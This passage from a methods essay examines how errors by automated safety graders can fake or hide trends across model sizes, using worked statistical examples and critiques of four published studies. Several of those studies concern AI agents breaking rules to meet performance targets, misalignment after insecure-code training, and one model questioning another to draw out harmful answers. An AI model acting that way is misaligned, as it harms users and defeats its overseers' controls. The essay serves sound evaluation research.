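The small model writes few of the long outputs that matter most for the large one. A random sample of 200 safe outputs from the 1B model would contain about 25 long ones. The uncertainty from those 25 would give the 70B model's corrected rate a standard error of about 6.6 points. Oversampling the 1B model's long outputs helps, but it cannot show whether the grader treats the 70B model's long outputs differently. Chen and colleagues leave two problems to future work: error rates that vary with features of the output, and shifts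 in response style.

A second option is to assume that error rates change smoothly with the logarithm of model size. This works best for a model between two audited sizes. For example, if the false-positive rate rises linearly with log size from 2% at 1B to 8% at 70B, auditing 200 safe outputs at each of those sizes gives an estimate of 6% for a 17B model, with a standard error of 1.3 points.

The weakest assumption is that the error rates lie within some range. Suppose the grader's sensitivity on the 70B model is between 70% and 95%, and its false-positive rate is between 1% and 10%. A measured rate of 11.6% is then compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.9% to 15.4%. If the 1B model's true rate is 5%, the 70B model's true rate could be lower or much higher.

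Researchers can also calculate what error rate would account for the whole trend. With a sensitivity of 80%, the apparent rise disappears if the false-positive rate on the 70B model is 8%. A rate that high is plausible if the grader's false-positive rate was between 1% and 9% on similar models, and the apparent rise is then weak evidence of a real increase.

### Extrapolating to a larger model

Applying a grader's error rates on small models to a larger, unaudited one is extrapolation, because there are no labelled outputs to show how the grader behaves at that size. The larger model may write kinds of output that the smaller ones rarely produced, such as convincing but useless instructions, or technical material beyond the grader's knowledge. A pattern in the grader's error rates on the smaller models cannot rule this out.

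Extrapolation is imprecise even if the pattern continues. Suppose false-positive rates are 2%, 4% and 6% for the 1B, 4B and 17B models, and researchers audit 200 safe outputs from each. A straight line predicts 8% for the 70B model, with a 95% margin of 4.7 points. Within that margin, the 70B model's corrected rate ranges from −1.6% to 10.8%. Auditing 200 safe outputs from the 70B model would reduce the margin to 3.8 points, without assuming a straight line.

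If the error rates don't follow a straight line across the models, the correction also leaves part of the false trend in place. Suppose the false-positive rate doubles from each model to the next largest, going from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%. A straight line fitted to the first three rates predicts 5.3% for the 70B model, so its corrected rate is 8.4% instead of 5%. With 200 safe outputs per model, the curve in the first three rates is too slight to detect.

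The largest model is often the newest and has the most influence on the slope, so leaving it out of the audit makes the error rate that most affects the trend the least certain. Researchers who cannot audit every size should audit the smallest and largest models first and estimate the error rates for the sizes in between.

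## Reporting grader error beside the trend

A reader who sees only a curve of measured rates cannot tell how much of it comes from grader error. To judge that, they need the grader's error rates on each model, the audit counts behind those rates, and a corrected curve on the same chart as the raw one. Including the raw curve shows how much the conclusion depends on the correction and lets other researchers try a different correction. A correction based on few labels can also create false differences between models, as it did when Lee and colleagues ranked chatbots.

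### A model report for the running example

Suppose humans labelled a random sample of 300 outputs from each model, and the counts were close to those expected from the true error rates. The study could then publish this table, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | 1B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs generated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Outputs excluded | 0 | 0 |
| Grader labels, flagged and passed | 590 and 9,410 | 1,160 and 8,840 |
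| Measured rate | 5.9% (5.4–6.4%) | 11.6% (11.0–12.2%) |
| Human labels, unsafe and safe | 15 and 285 | 15 and 285 |
| Sensitivity | 12 of 15, 80% (55–93%) | 12 of 15, 80% (55–93%) |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 285, 2.1% (1.0–4.5%) | 24 of 285, 8.4% (5.7–12.2%) |
| Youden's J | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Corrected rate (PPI++) | 4.9% (3.2–6.7%) | 4.9% (2.7–7.0%) |

The text beside it could be short:

> The measured rate of unsafe behaviour rose by 5.7 points from the 1B model to the 70B model (95% interval 4.9 to 6.5). After correction with separate human labels for each model, the change was −0.1 points (−2.8 to 2.7). The grader's false-positive rate was 6.3 points higher on the 70B model (2.7 to 9.9). These results give no evidence that unsafe behaviour changes with size, but they are compatible with a rise or fall of almost 3 points. The grader version, instructions and threshold were the same for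 both models.

The counts matter as much as the percentages. "Sensitivity 80%" sounds well established until the reader sees that it depends on 15 outputs.

The report should also give the grader's exact version and settings, so that others can run the same grader. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, identify the version of Claude Haiku 4.5 they used by its date.

A report should state how many outputs were excluded for each model and why. If the grader had returned no usable label for 2% of the 70B model's outputs, and 5% of the rest were unsafe, the true rate over all its outputs could be between 4.9% and 6.9%.

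### A joint bootstrap for the slope

The intervals in the table treat the 10,000 outputs from each model as independent. Many studies instead collect several completions of each prompt and give every model the same prompts. Completions of one prompt tend to get the same label, so they carry less information than answers to different prompts. Shared prompts have the opposite effect on a comparison, because a prompt that draws unsafe answers from one model often does so from the other, and that variation partly cancels. A joint bootstrap accounts for both effects and for the uncertainty in the audit:

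1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Keep all the outputs for each drawn prompt, from every model, together with their grader labels.
2. Draw audit outputs with replacement, separately within each model and each cell of the audit, and keep their sampling weights.
3. Recalculate every model's corrected rate, then fit the slope of those rates against the logarithm of model size.
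4. Repeat this several thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the slopes is the interval.

Fiedler also resamples audit items separately from test items and keeps the models paired on each question. This suits an audit set that is separate from the graded outputs. If the audit is a random sample of those same outputs, researchers can resample the prompts once and keep the human labels attached. Audit outputs that share a prompt should also stay together.

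Suppose the running example used 500 prompts with 20 completions each. The grader's labels on two completions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, and the two models' average labels on each prompt have a correlation of 0.5.

| What the bootstrap resamples | Standard error of the measured change |
|---|---|
| Individual outputs | 0.40 points |
| Prompts, drawn separately for each model | 0.87 points |
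| Prompts, drawn once for both models | 0.63 points |

Resampling only the prompts would give the corrected change a 95% margin of about 0.6 points. Resampling the audit as well raises the margin to about 2.8 points, or 1.5 points per tenfold increase in model size. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 600 human labels, so an interval that left them out would be far too narrow.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) shows the value of pairing. Li and colleagues gave AI agents 40 scenarios in which breaking a rule would help to meet a performance target. Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 62.8% of runs and Qwen3.6-27B in 43.8%, and their separate intervals overlap. When Li and colleagues resampled the same scenarios for both models, the interval for the 19.1-point difference was 5.2 to 32.9, which excludes zero. But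 they resampled only scenarios and took the graders' scores as given, so the interval leaves out grader error.

Whether to resample prompts depends on the claim. Einwiller and colleagues held their questionnaire statements fixed and resampled the repeated answers to each statement, because the questionnaires are meant to cover the whole concept. They resampled their realistic writing tasks, which are a sample from many possible ones. A claim about how models behave on harmful requests in general also requires resampling the prompts.

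If an audit finds no false positives, every bootstrap resample will also have none, so the interval for the false positive rate will have zero width. The same thing happened in Li and colleagues' scenarios, where Claude Opus 4.7 had no misaligned runs. Its bootstrap interval ran from 0.0% to 0.0%, and they added an upper limit of 8.8% from an exact formula. Even in the running example, where the audit found three missed outputs per model, about one resample in 20 would contain none for a given model.

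### Tipping-point analysis

In a tipping-point analysis, researchers calculate how large the grader's error would have to be to overturn their conclusion. In the running example, if the true rate is 5% and the grader's sensitivity is 80% for both models, the tipping point is a 6.0-point rise in the false-positive rate.

The audit estimated a rise of 6.3 points, with an interval of 2.7 to 9.9. The tipping point is well within that interval, so grader error could explain the whole measured trend.

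Suppose the audit had instead found 7 false positives among 266 safe outputs from the 70B model. The rise in the false-positive rate would be 0.5 points, with an interval of −2.0 to 3.1, and the tipping point of 6.0 would be well above that interval. False positives could explain at most about 2.9 points of the measured rise. The rest would have to come from a real increase or a change in sensitivity. Even if sensitivity rose to 100%, the false-positive rate would still have to rise by 4.9 points to explain the rest of the trend.

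Researchers should also give the tipping point for weaker versions of their claim. In the running example, a three-point rise in false positives would halve the trend, which may be enough to change a reader's view of the result.

Readers can apply a simpler check to a published trend without an audit. If the true rate is flat, the change in the measured rate is a weighted average of the changes in the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate, so at least one of these must have changed by at least as many points as the measured rate. A 60-point trend would require an extraordinary change in the grader's behaviour, but a 5-point trend would not.

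### What a second grader adds

Running a second grader over every output costs little compared with human labelling, and it can reveal differential error. Suppose the second grader gives the same labels as the first, except that it passes 570 safe outputs from the 70B model that the first one flagged. It then measures an unsafe rate of 5.9% for both models, whereas the first grader's rate nearly doubles with size. At least one of the graders must therefore err differently on the two models.

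A single agreement figure would hide how the graders' trends differ. The graders agree on 100% of the 1B model's outputs and 94.3% of the 70B model's, or 97% overall, which most readers would find reassuring. Publishing each grader's trend is much more informative. It also helps researchers decide which outputs humans should label, since a sample of 50 from the 570 disputed outputs would quickly show which grader was right.

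A second grader helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Latent-class models require the same condition. If both graders wrongly flag the same safe outputs, they agree on those outputs and produce the same false trend.

### Four published trends

In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2026) paired models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters in conversations where one tried to get harmful answers from the other. The table compares these two studies with Schreiber and Goldstein's work on misalignment and Li and colleagues' benchmark.

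| Study | Claimed trend | Grader validation | Grader error by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Models become safer with size | 272 human-labelled responses from six models | Not in the main text |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Misalignment after insecure-code training grows with size | Second grader on 100 completions from five models | Left to future work |
| Nathanson and colleagues | Harm grows with the questioning model's size relative to the answering model's | Average of three graders, no human labels | No |
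| Li and colleagues | Between generations, misbehaviour rose in four model families and fell in five | Agreement among four graders, no human labels | Only graders' leniency towards their own outputs |

Jiang and colleagues report the only human audit among the four studies. Their largest trend is also the hardest to attribute to grader error. On one set of harmful requests, the measured unsafe rate fell from 80.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 to 15.3% for the full 671-billion-parameter model. If the true rate were the same for both models, the grader's sensitivity or false-positive rate would have to differ between them by at least 65.5 points. Such a large difference is hard to believe when the grader agreed with humans on 88.2% of the audited responses. On a second set of requests, the unsafe rate fell from 51.2% to 37.2%. Grader error is a much more plausible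 explanation for this drop, because it would require a difference of only 14 points.

The audit can't settle the matter because the only R1 models it covers have 7 and 8 billion parameters. No human checked the grader on the smallest model or on any of the four largest. The annotators marked 88 of the original 360 responses as "unsure", and Jiang and colleagues dropped them. Depending on how the grader did on those 88, its accuracy over all 360 could be from 67% to 91%.

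The published summary statistics also don't show which type of error the grader makes. If "unsafe" is the positive class, the accuracy, F1 score and correlation (0.776) are consistent with two graders that make very different errors.

| | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses wrongly flagged | 29 of 170 (17%) | 3 of 144 (2%) |
| Unsafe responses missed | 3 of 102 (3%) | 29 of 128 (23%) |

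Applying the first pair of error rates to every model would give the full R1 a corrected unsafe rate below zero on the first set of requests. Applying the second pair would give the smallest model a corrected rate above 100%. Either result could come from chance errors in the audit or from error rates that change with model size. Publishing the four counts for each model would have removed the ambiguity.

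Schreiber and Goldstein's design gives some protection that the other studies lack. For each model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, so any bias that shifts both versions' scores equally does not affect the gap between them. But the measured gap still depends on how well the grader separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. With yes-or-no labels, suppose the true gap is 10 points at every size, and J rises from 0.58 on small models to 0.88 on large ones because misaligned answers become easier to recognise. The measured gap would then widen from 5.8 to 8.8 points.

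Their validation was not designed to detect this. It covered about 20 completions per model, chosen to balance low, middle and high scores. Agreement with the second grader, GPT-4.1-mini, was moderate (Krippendorff's α = 0.63, just below the usual threshold of 0.667). GPT-4.1-mini gave an extreme score of 0 or 10 to 81% of the completions, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference in average score between the insecure and secure versions in this sample was 0.54 under the first grader and 1.04 under the second. The main trend depends on how such differences vary across 13 models, so rescoring all 13 with a second grader would be worthwhile. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects could be driving the correlation.

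In Nathanson and colleagues' study, exclusions may matter as much as grading. They dropped runs in which the questioning model refused to take part, which left 4,684 of 6,000. A single grader's label was enough to classify a run as a refusal. This filter removed 59% of Llama-3.1-8B's runs but only 0.3% of Qwen2.5-72B's. The paper describes refusals as falling with model size in one place and as poorly predicted by size in another.

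Suppose these two models both averaged 3 on the five-point harm scale in the runs that remained. If the researchers had kept the refused runs and given them the lowest score, 1, the averages would have been 1.8 and 3.0. Both methods are reasonable, but the first measures harm only in runs without a refusal, while the second measures it across all runs. Both depend on refusal labels that no human checked. The reported correlation between harm and relative size (r = 0.51) therefore describes the graders' scores on a filtered set of runs. Nathanson and colleagues warn that using language models to judge language models risks circularity.

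Li and colleagues are careful about sampling error. They base their claim about worsening safety on the only two of the nine changes between generations whose intervals excluded zero, a 22.8-point rise in the misbehaviour rate for Grok and a 14.9-point rise for GPT.

The evidence about the graders is weaker than it looks. At least three of the four graders agreed on whether a run counted as misbehaviour in 96.5% of cases. But the published pairwise comparisons between graders cover 950 runs, exactly the number of valid runs from the 12 current models. They therefore seem to describe agreement only on the newer models, not on the predecessors those models are compared with.

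The panel also appears to change between generations. Li and colleagues left out each grader's scores of its own outputs, so three graders scored Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.5, while four scored their predecessors. This makes the newer models easier to flag, because the panel takes the median, and two votes for misbehaviour are enough on a panel of three but usually not on a panel of four. When Li and colleagues rescored the newer models with all four graders, three runs from each changed from misbehaviour to safe. With those scores, the rises would be about 19 points for Grok and 11 for GPT. The change of panel explains only a small part of either rise, though errors that all four graders share could still explain more.

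The average scores are another reason to publish label counts. A run counted as misbehaviour if it scored 3 or more out of 5. Llama 4 Maverick had a lower misbehaviour rate than GPT-5.5 (16.2% against 21.2%) but a much higher average score (1.68 against 0.71). These figures imply that Llama's runs below 3 averaged at least 1.0, while GPT-5.5's averaged less than 0.1. Many of Llama's runs were therefore much closer to the threshold, and a slightly stricter grader could reverse the order of the two models.

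The same study compares sizes within two families. The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss misbehaved in 10 runs where the 20-billion version did not, and the reverse happened in 4. If the runs are independent, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. In the Qwen family, the larger model was safer in 13 runs and less safe in 1. The net differences are 6 and 12 runs out of 80, so a modest number of wrong labels concentrated in one model's runs could change either result.

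### Reporting guidance

Published guidance covers parts of this problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting, and is meant to ensure that outsiders have enough information to judge an evaluation's quality. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) uses the standard to compare three reports from spring 2025. The current version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological evaluations, not studies of refusal or emergent misalignment. It also addresses reports on individual models, whereas reporting a trend requires comparable details for every model in the series.

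The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft, AI 800-2, on running automated benchmarks of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The draft's practices are voluntary, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes, so it does not oblige anyone to validate a grader.

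The other document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), is about measuring uncertainty. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, a kind of regression that can separate variation between questions from variation between models. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that it distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from "generalized accuracy", which extends to similar questions, and that the two may differ and need separate calculations. Researchers choose between the same two measures when they decide whether a bootstrap should resample prompts.

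NIST demonstrates the method on 22 models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The benchmark questions have known answers, so the demonstration does not involve a grader's judgement about safety. Applying the method only to a safety grader's labels would give a better interval around the measured rate, but the rate would be just as biased. Estimating the true rate also requires human labels.

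Fiedler deals with grader error directly, in a checklist of seven items:

1. Say whether results are raw or corrected, and name the correction.
2. Treat estimating one model's rate and comparing models as separate tasks.
3. Say whether the models share error rates, justify any sharing, and give the size of the audit.
4. Give confidence intervals and say which sources of chance they include.
5. Give the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals.
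6. For comparisons, give the difference in J between models, with an interval.
7. If these checks reveal a problem, weaken the claim.

A size study also needs to report three things the checklist does not ask for: the grader's version and instructions, the count of each label, and the share of outputs excluded from each model. The sixth item should also cover the differences in sensitivity and specificity separately, because they can offset each other in J.

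The last item is the easiest to apply to already published work. Fiedler warns against picking the correction that gives the most favourable estimate after a bad check. For Nathanson and colleagues, the weaker claim would be that three graders gave higher harm scores when the questioning model was larger than the answering one. Humans would still need to label a sample from each model to establish whether the answers were really more harmful.
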